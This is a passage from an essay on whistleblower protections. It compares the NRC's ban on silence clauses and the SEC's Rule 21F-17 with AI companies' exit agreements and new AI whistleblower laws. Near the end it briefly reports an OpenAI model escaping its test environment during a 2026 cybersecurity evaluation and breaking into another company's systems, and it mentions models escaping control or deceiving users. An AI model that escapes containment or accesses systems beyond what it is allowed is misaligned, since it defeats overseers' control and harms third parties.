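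In 2024 the NRC cited Holtec, which is dismantling the closed Indian Point plant north of New York City, over severance agreements from 2022 and 2023. The agency had no evidence that the agreements had silenced anyone, and the company corrected them.

A company breaks the ban by putting a forbidden term in an agreement, so it was no defence that the term had silenced no one. Still, it is fair to treat such a case as less serious than Macktal's, because a personnel department can copy a standard confidentiality paragraph without thinking about regulators.

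This mistake is likely at a closing plant because many employees leave within a few years, often on the same printed terms, so one bad clause can affect all of them. What these employees know about how the plant was run still matters while spent fuel remains on the site.

### The NRC's own nondisclosure agreements

In 2024 the NRC's Inspector General, who audits the agency independently, found that the agency's own nondisclosure agreements lacked wording that federal law requires. Since 2012, federal agencies have had to state in any such agreement with employees that it does not override their rights to report wrongdoing, including to Congress or an inspector general.

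This is close to the statement that the NRC declined to require in nuclear employment agreements in 1990. Congress later required the reminder for the government's own employees, in the document that might otherwise discourage them from reporting. The Inspector General's finding concerned missing wording, which is less serious than a clause forbidding reports. Still, the agency overlooked a mandatory sentence in its own forms, which suggests that a licensee could easily overlook an optional one.

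### New reactors and the rewriting of the NRC's rules

The ban depends on which part of the regulations a company uses, not on the kind of reactor it builds. Part 50, which contains 10 CFR 50.7(f), is the traditional route and requires one permit to build a plant and a separate licence to run it. Part 52 allows a company to apply for a single combined licence and has its own copy of the ban in 10 CFR 52.5(f). In 2024 the NRC proposed a third route, Part 53, designed for newer types of reactor, with an employee protection section modelled on the existing ones. Without this section, a company licensed under Part 53 might argue that the older paragraphs did not apply to it.

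In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to undertake a much larger revision, rewriting its regulations as a whole and issuing final rules by late November 2026. After changes on that scale, the paragraph numbers that lawyers have copied into settlement forms since the 1990s are unreliable, and anyone drafting or signing an agreement needs to check the text in force at the time.

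The ban is easier to change than Section 211, the law against retaliation. Only Congress can repeal Section 211, but the NRC can change the ban by making another rule, if it gives reasons a court will accept. Without the ban, the Labor Department could still refuse to approve a silence clause in a Section 211 settlement, and a worker in John Delcore's position could still file a complaint about being offered one. But the NRC would lose its clearest ground for penalising a company over a severance form like Holtec's, which no worker had challenged and no other agency was going to read.

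## From securities law to AI companies' exit agreements, 2011 to 2026

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, has its own ban on silencing whistleblowers. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offered rewards and protection to people who report violations of securities law, and the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which took effect on 12 August 2011, forbids anyone to impede such reports. The rule applies to companies whether or not they hold a licence, so whistleblowers' lawyers could later use it against an AI developer.

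The current rule, published in the eCFR as *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, forbids any person to "take any action to impede" someone from communicating directly with SEC staff about "a possible securities law violation". Prohibited actions include enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement against such a report. The rule exempts certain information that lawyers hold about their clients.

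Once an employee has contacted the SEC, the rule also lets SEC staff talk to that employee without the consent of the company's lawyers. Legal ethics normally stop a lawyer from speaking to someone on the other side who has a lawyer, and without this provision a company might have used that principle to sit in on the conversation. The NRC's 1990 rule has no equivalent provision.

### The case against KBR

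In April 2015 the SEC announced its first case over the wording of a confidentiality agreement, against the Houston engineering firm KBR (*Companies Cannot Stifle Whistleblowers in Confidentiality Agreements*, 2015). KBR was a successor of Brown & Root, which had paid Joseph Macktal to stay out of the Comanche Peak hearing. The Washington Times (2015) still called the company "KBR-Brown & Root".

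KBR put its silence clause in a witness form, not a settlement. When employees reported suspected wrongdoing, the company's investigators had witnesses, usually including the people who had complained, sign the form before being interviewed. The SEC's *In the Matter of KBR, Inc* (2015) reproduces the form, under which witnesses could not discuss the interview or its subject "without the prior authorization of the Law Department", and KBR could fire anyone who did.

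An employee who had told a KBR investigator about false accounts therefore needed KBR's permission to tell the SEC the same thing. The NRC had banned this kind of restriction on nuclear workers in 1990.

The SEC knew of no case in which the form had stopped an employee from reporting or KBR had enforced it. It still found a violation, because the form threatened employees with dismissal for talking. KBR agreed to pay $130,000 without admitting or denying the findings. The fine was about $5 for each of its 27,000 employees, so it alone would hardly have deterred a company of that size.

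The other terms probably did more good. KBR added a paragraph to the form stating that employees could report possible violations to any government agency without asking the company or telling it afterwards. It also agreed to make reasonable efforts to contact its American employees who had signed the old form since August 2011.

KBR (2015) replied that it had only meant to protect its privileged internal investigations. That purpose was genuine, and a federal appeals court had accepted in 2014 that one of these investigations was privileged. But the form was not limited to that purpose, and a witness who read it could not know that the company would never enforce it. Because KBR settled, no court decided whether merely including such a sentence in a form is an "action to impede".

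KKC is the law firm of Stephen Kohn, who had represented Macktal. Its *Rule 21F-17 Violations* page credits the case to a client of the firm, though the page also advertises the firm's services.

### How the SEC's rule differs from the nuclear ban

Rule 21F-17 binds every "person" and protects every "individual", not just employers and employees. That is close to the scope Commissioner Curtiss thought the reasoning behind the 1990 rule required. In January 2024 the SEC fined a J.P. Morgan brokerage $18 million for paying customers to settle complaints on terms that let them answer the SEC's questions but not approach the agency themselves. The 1990 rule would not cover a similar deal between a power company and a neighbour or former business partner, as the National Whistleblower Center found when it complained about Tex-La.

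The nuclear ban is broader in other ways. Rule 21F-17 protects direct contact with SEC staff but does not mention hearings, so it might allow a clause like Lorenzo Polizzi's, which restricted only testimony. The SEC's rule also covers only possible violations of securities law, whereas a nuclear worker can report any matter within the NRC's responsibilities, even if no one has broken a rule.

This second limit is important for AI. A researcher might think a model gives too much help with cyberattacks. That is not in itself a securities matter, but it could become one if the company had told investors that its tests showed the opposite, because misleading investors is fraud. The researcher would have to know what the company told investors, which may have nothing to do with the researcher's job.

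### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was asking departing employees to promise not to criticise it for the rest of their lives. Even admitting that the promise existed would break it, according to the passage quoted in Willison (2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and then broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity.

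Equity is a share in the company's value, and at OpenAI it often made up most of what people earned. It vests once the employee has worked there long enough, and from then on people tend to regard it as theirs, like salary already paid.

OpenAI documents that Vox published the following week show how the threat worked. A departing employee had 60 days to sign a release of claims or lose the vested units. The release that OpenAI eventually sent also contained a non-disparagement clause and a duty to keep the agreement secret. A new employee who read about the condition would have had little reason to worry, because a release of claims is normally just a promise not to sue.

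In at least two cases OpenAI gave people seven days to sign their exit agreements. One former employee refused the first version and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then told him that he could not take part in future sales of equity unless he signed. OpenAI was privately held and these occasional sales were the main way to turn equity into money, so he could have kept his equity but been unable to sell it.

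Brown & Root offered Macktal new money, whereas OpenAI offered people what they had already earned, and the sums were far larger. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, risked nearly $2 million. Someone with that much at stake could afford a better lawyer than Macktal could, but had only a week to find one.

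Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on 18 May. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. The documents make his account harder to accept. Gizmodo noted that Altman and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had reportedly signed some of the provisions. In April 2023 Altman had also signed the incorporation papers of the company that held the equity, and those papers included the power to cancel it. His signature does not prove that he knew, because executives sign many documents they have not read closely. In 2025 a former employee disputed Altman's account in a court declaration, part of an attempt by twelve former staff to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (Fortune, 2025).

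OpenAI gave way on 23 May 2024, telling former employees in a memo quoted by NBC Los Angeles that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed. It promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release people from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". A mutual clause also stops the company from criticising the employee, so the employee may want to keep it.

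Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI had released a majority of its past employees from these clauses. They still had to follow their confidentiality agreements, which are standard at technology companies. So a former researcher could now call OpenAI reckless without losing money, but could not necessarily publish the test results behind that opinion.

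OpenAI acted within a week of the first article, whereas the Labor Department took almost seven years to reject Macktal's settlement. Publicity worked quickly because OpenAI had to keep recruiting researchers who had many other offers, and because Kokotajlo had left without signing and could talk. It would work less well at a company that the press was not covering.

### The complaint to the SEC

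In June 2024 one or more OpenAI whistleblowers filed a formal complaint with the SEC, and on 1 July their lawyers wrote to its chairman, Gary Gensler. Stephen Kohn, a lawyer for the whistleblowers, called OpenAI's agreements "clear violations of the Dodd Frank Act" in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* (2024) and suggested that they might also break federal laws against obstructing justice. He wanted the SEC to investigate the agreements and any misconduct they had frightened people out of disclosing.

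The complaint went beyond the exit papers that Vox had published. It alleged that OpenAI's agreements made no exception for reports to the SEC, required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and made them give up government whistleblower rewards. If the agreements did require consent, they closely resembled KBR's form, which the SEC had already treated as a violation. The non-disparagement clause on its own is less clearly a violation, since a report to a regulator is not obviously disparagement.

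The SEC's whistleblower protection rule also applies to companies whose shares do not trade on a stock exchange, such as OpenAI. In September 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements required departing employees to give up whistleblower awards.

The letter asked the SEC to make OpenAI hand over every agreement with a nondisclosure clause, tell current and former employees of their right to report, and pay a fine for each improper agreement. The first two requests resemble what the NRC did in 1989, except that Victor Stello let the nuclear companies search their own files.

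OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. This was a reasonable answer for people who left after May 2024, but OpenAI did not say whether its earlier agreements had broken the law. Under the reasoning in KBR's case, correcting those agreements later would not have undone any violation.

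Kohn told The Washington Post that the SEC had responded to the complaint by mid-July (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*). The reporters could not establish whether the SEC had opened an investigation. The SEC usually keeps its investigations confidential until it brings a case, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence either way.

The complaint had a clearer effect in Congress. The Post got the letter from the office of Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa. Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August that the agreements might be "stifling your employees from making protected disclosures to government regulators". In May 2025 he introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers.

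### Other AI companies

Like OpenAI, the AI developer Anthropic had used non-disparagement clauses in some of its severance agreements, according to Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders. He wrote in July 2024 that the company had been removing them since June and would not enforce them against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns.

At Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, the clause was in the employment contract itself and still applied after people left. In the autumn of 2026, staff petitioned managers to remove it. Google replied that it did not plan to enforce the clause against former employees and had begun leaving it out of new contracts, but it had not changed the old ones, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. One employee argued that the only purpose of an unenforceable clause was to "basically intimidate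 people".

The employee had a point, because a company that will never enforce a clause loses nothing by deleting it. Former staff also need to know the company's intentions, and some may not have seen a statement to a newspaper. In 1989 the NRC made companies tell each affected worker directly that they would not enforce the restriction.

British law already limits the clause for staff in London. Under section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996, a contract term is void to the extent that it stops a worker from making a protected disclosure. Such disclosures can concern danger to anyone's health or safety, even if nobody has broken the law. But the section imposes no fine on an employer for writing such a clause, and neither did Secretary Dole's ruling on Polizzi's settlement.

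*Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports growing frustration among the London staff. One of them, the research engineer Sofia Liguori, worked on using AI to make electricity grids more efficient. She objected to Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud services to Israel. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) credits her with helping to force Google's change of course on former staff. Unlike a nuclear inspector's concerns, her objection was mainly moral and political. She directed it at colleagues and the public, so a rule that protected only reports to a safety regulator would not have helped her.

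### The law in December 2026

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the most specific state law. It applies to companies that train AI models using more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold only the largest models reach. They may not "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into a rule, regulation, policy, or contract" that prevents certain employees from reporting certain dangers. The table compares SB 53 with the SEC's rule, New York's general whistleblower law and Grassley's bill.

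| | Who can report | To whom | About what | Effect on contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Any individual | SEC staff | "a possible securities law violation" | Nobody may "take any action to impede" the report |
| California SB 53 | Employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues with power to investigate | A "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's safety and transparency rules | Forbids a contract that "prevents" the report |
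| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Current and former employees, and some independent contractors | Supervisors and public bodies | A violation of law, or a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" | Forbids retaliation, with no separate ban on silence clauses |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | People who work for AI companies | Federal regulators, the attorney general, Congress and managers | A violation of federal law, a "substantial and specific" danger, or a security lapse that could let someone steal the technology | A contract could not waive the worker's rights |

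SB 53 leaves out most of the people who work at an AI company. Its contract ban does not cover an engineer who builds a model but has no responsibility for safety incidents, even if that engineer is the first to find a problem. The nuclear ban covers any employee, so an electrician like Macktal could report a fault in someone else's work. SB 53 separately forbids contracts that stop covered employees from using California's general whistleblower law, but that law mainly protects reports of illegal conduct.

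The definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow. It covers only a foreseeable and material risk that the company's model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Sayidali and colleagues say this threshold is too high, though they do not mention that SB 53 also protects reports of violations of its own rules.

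That second route may prove more useful. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a company promises to run a test and skips it, an employee with a safety role can report that without having to show that anyone might die.

The verb "prevents" is weaker than the wording of the 1990 rule, which also forbids terms that "otherwise discourage" a report. The difference could matter for threats like OpenAI's to vested equity. A company could argue that an employee who stands to lose $2 million is still free to report, so the contract prevents nothing. A court might well reject this argument, but the company could hardly make it under the NRC's wording.

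SB 53 would allow a non-disparagement clause that made an exception for the protected reports. Under such a clause, a company could still forbid a former employee from ever criticising it in a newspaper. SB 53 would therefore not have banned the part of OpenAI's agreement that caused the most anger in 2024.

New York's RAISE Act, its new law on frontier AI, takes effect in January 2027. It has no counterpart to SB 53's section on employees' contracts, because legislators dropped employee protections that were in an earlier version of the bill. Workers in New York can rely on section 740, which is broader than SB 53 because it covers dangers well short of catastrophe. But they must usually make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body, with exceptions such as imminent danger. The NRC rejected a similar condition in 1990.

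Sayidali and colleagues write that states mostly protect reports of illegal conduct, and they name New York as the only exception. Illinois should be another, because since January 2025 its general Whistleblower Act has also protected reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. Workers there have this protection independently of SB 315, the state's new law on frontier AI.

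Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would set a national standard. Its supporters argue that existing federal laws each cover a particular kind of wrongdoing, which leaves gaps in protection for private-sector workers. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation in 2026 and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It is unclear whether federal law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned the government. Under SB 53, the employee might have had trouble showing that the break-in threatened 50 lives or $1 billion in damage, whereas Grassley's bill would require only a reasonable belief that the danger was substantial and specific.

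The bill would send retaliation complaints to the Labor Department, as Section 210 did for nuclear workers, and bar companies from forcing these disputes into private arbitration. But it would mainly protect people after a company had retaliated. A term that waived workers' rights under the bill would have no effect, but no agency would have a power like the NRC's to fine a company for writing a silence clause that nobody had challenged.

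Congress had not passed the bill when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August 2026. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons of Delaware had proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. This gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. A separate bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, would also protect whistleblowers.

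### The companies' case for confidentiality

AI companies have good reasons to keep some things secret. A competitor that learned how a company trained its best model could copy work that had cost billions of dollars. Some safety information is also dangerous. A report that a model can help make a pathogen may have to include the questions that got it to do so, and a detailed account of a security flaw can help thieves exploit it.

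Internal safety work can also depend on confidentiality. KBR's lawyers had a fair point that witnesses speak more freely, and are less able to match their stories, if an investigation stays private. An AI company could similarly argue that its researchers will write blunter reports about a model if they don't expect the reports to reach the press.

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, accusing them of sharing confidential material (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*). The three believed OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken about safety (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). Both could be true, since a company may enforce a real rule more strictly against its critics. Macktal made the same complaint about Brown & Root's attendance policy.

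An agency or a court with access to the files could compare how OpenAI had treated other people who mishandled information, but the public cannot. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, took the firings as evidence that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

The case for secrecy is much weaker when an employee reports to the government. In 1990, the NRC told Westinghouse that the agency could receive proprietary information and keep it confidential. SB 53 takes a similar approach by exempting employees' reports from California's public records law. Since 2016, federal trade secrets law has also protected people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A researcher who reports a danger that breaks no law may not be protected,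 and the company could threaten to sue over the trade secret even if its contract contained no silence clause.

Protecting secrets is a poor reason for a non-disparagement clause, because a confidentiality agreement already does that. The clause adds a ban on criticism that reveals no secrets. A company may still want one to end a bitter dispute with an executive, especially if both sides agree to stop attacking each other. That is a reason for allowing a mutual clause in an individual settlement, but not for putting a one-sided clause in every employee's contract.

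### Nuclear and AI workers compared

The 1990 rule relied on the NRC's power over licences, which gave a utility reason to care about a contractor's settlement. American AI companies do not need a federal licence to train or release a model. Rule 21F-17 shows that a ban can work without licensing, since KBR did not need the SEC's permission to build anything. But such a ban still needs an agency that wants the information and can punish a company for blocking it.

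Nuclear workers also had a clearer standard to report against than AI researchers do. Charles Atchison could compare the work at Comanche Peak with its specification. An AI researcher may worry that a model deceives its users more often than the last one did, but no law sets an acceptable rate. SB 53 partly fills the gap by holding large companies to their own published frameworks, which they can revise if they publish the changes and their reasons.

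Then there is the question of whom to tell. Nuclear workers could go to the NRC, whose engineers understood reactors. An AI researcher has to choose a recipient according to the legal nature of the problem. Take someone in California who evaluates models for safety and thinks the company cut short its tests for help with cyberattacks:

- If the company's published framework promised those tests, the researcher can go to the state attorney general under SB 53.
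- If the company told investors that it had completed them, he or she can go to the SEC.
- If it did neither, SB 53 protects the report only if the researcher has reasonable cause to believe that the danger is catastrophic.

The researcher must work this out before speaking to anyone, and may be bound by an agreement that makes it risky to ask for advice. A single official office for receiving AI safety reports would make this much easier, even if it could not license models and only passed each report to the right agency.

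AI also has no equivalent of the nuclear licensing hearing, where witnesses testify under oath. Arguments about AI safety mostly take place in the press, in legislatures and among researchers. In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

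In 1990, the NRC declined to protect workers' disclosures to anyone outside the agency. It could defend that choice because workers could still reach inspectors with the power to shut down a plant. An AI rule with the same limit would not protect disclosures to the audience the letter's signatories most wanted to reach. Protecting every disclosure to the press would go too far, since journalists have no duty to keep a model's weaknesses secret. Banning one-sided non-disparagement clauses would be a more modest step. It would let people like Kokotajlo and Liguori criticise a company in public while leaving its confidentiality agreements in place, and it would not require first deciding which agency is responsible for AI.
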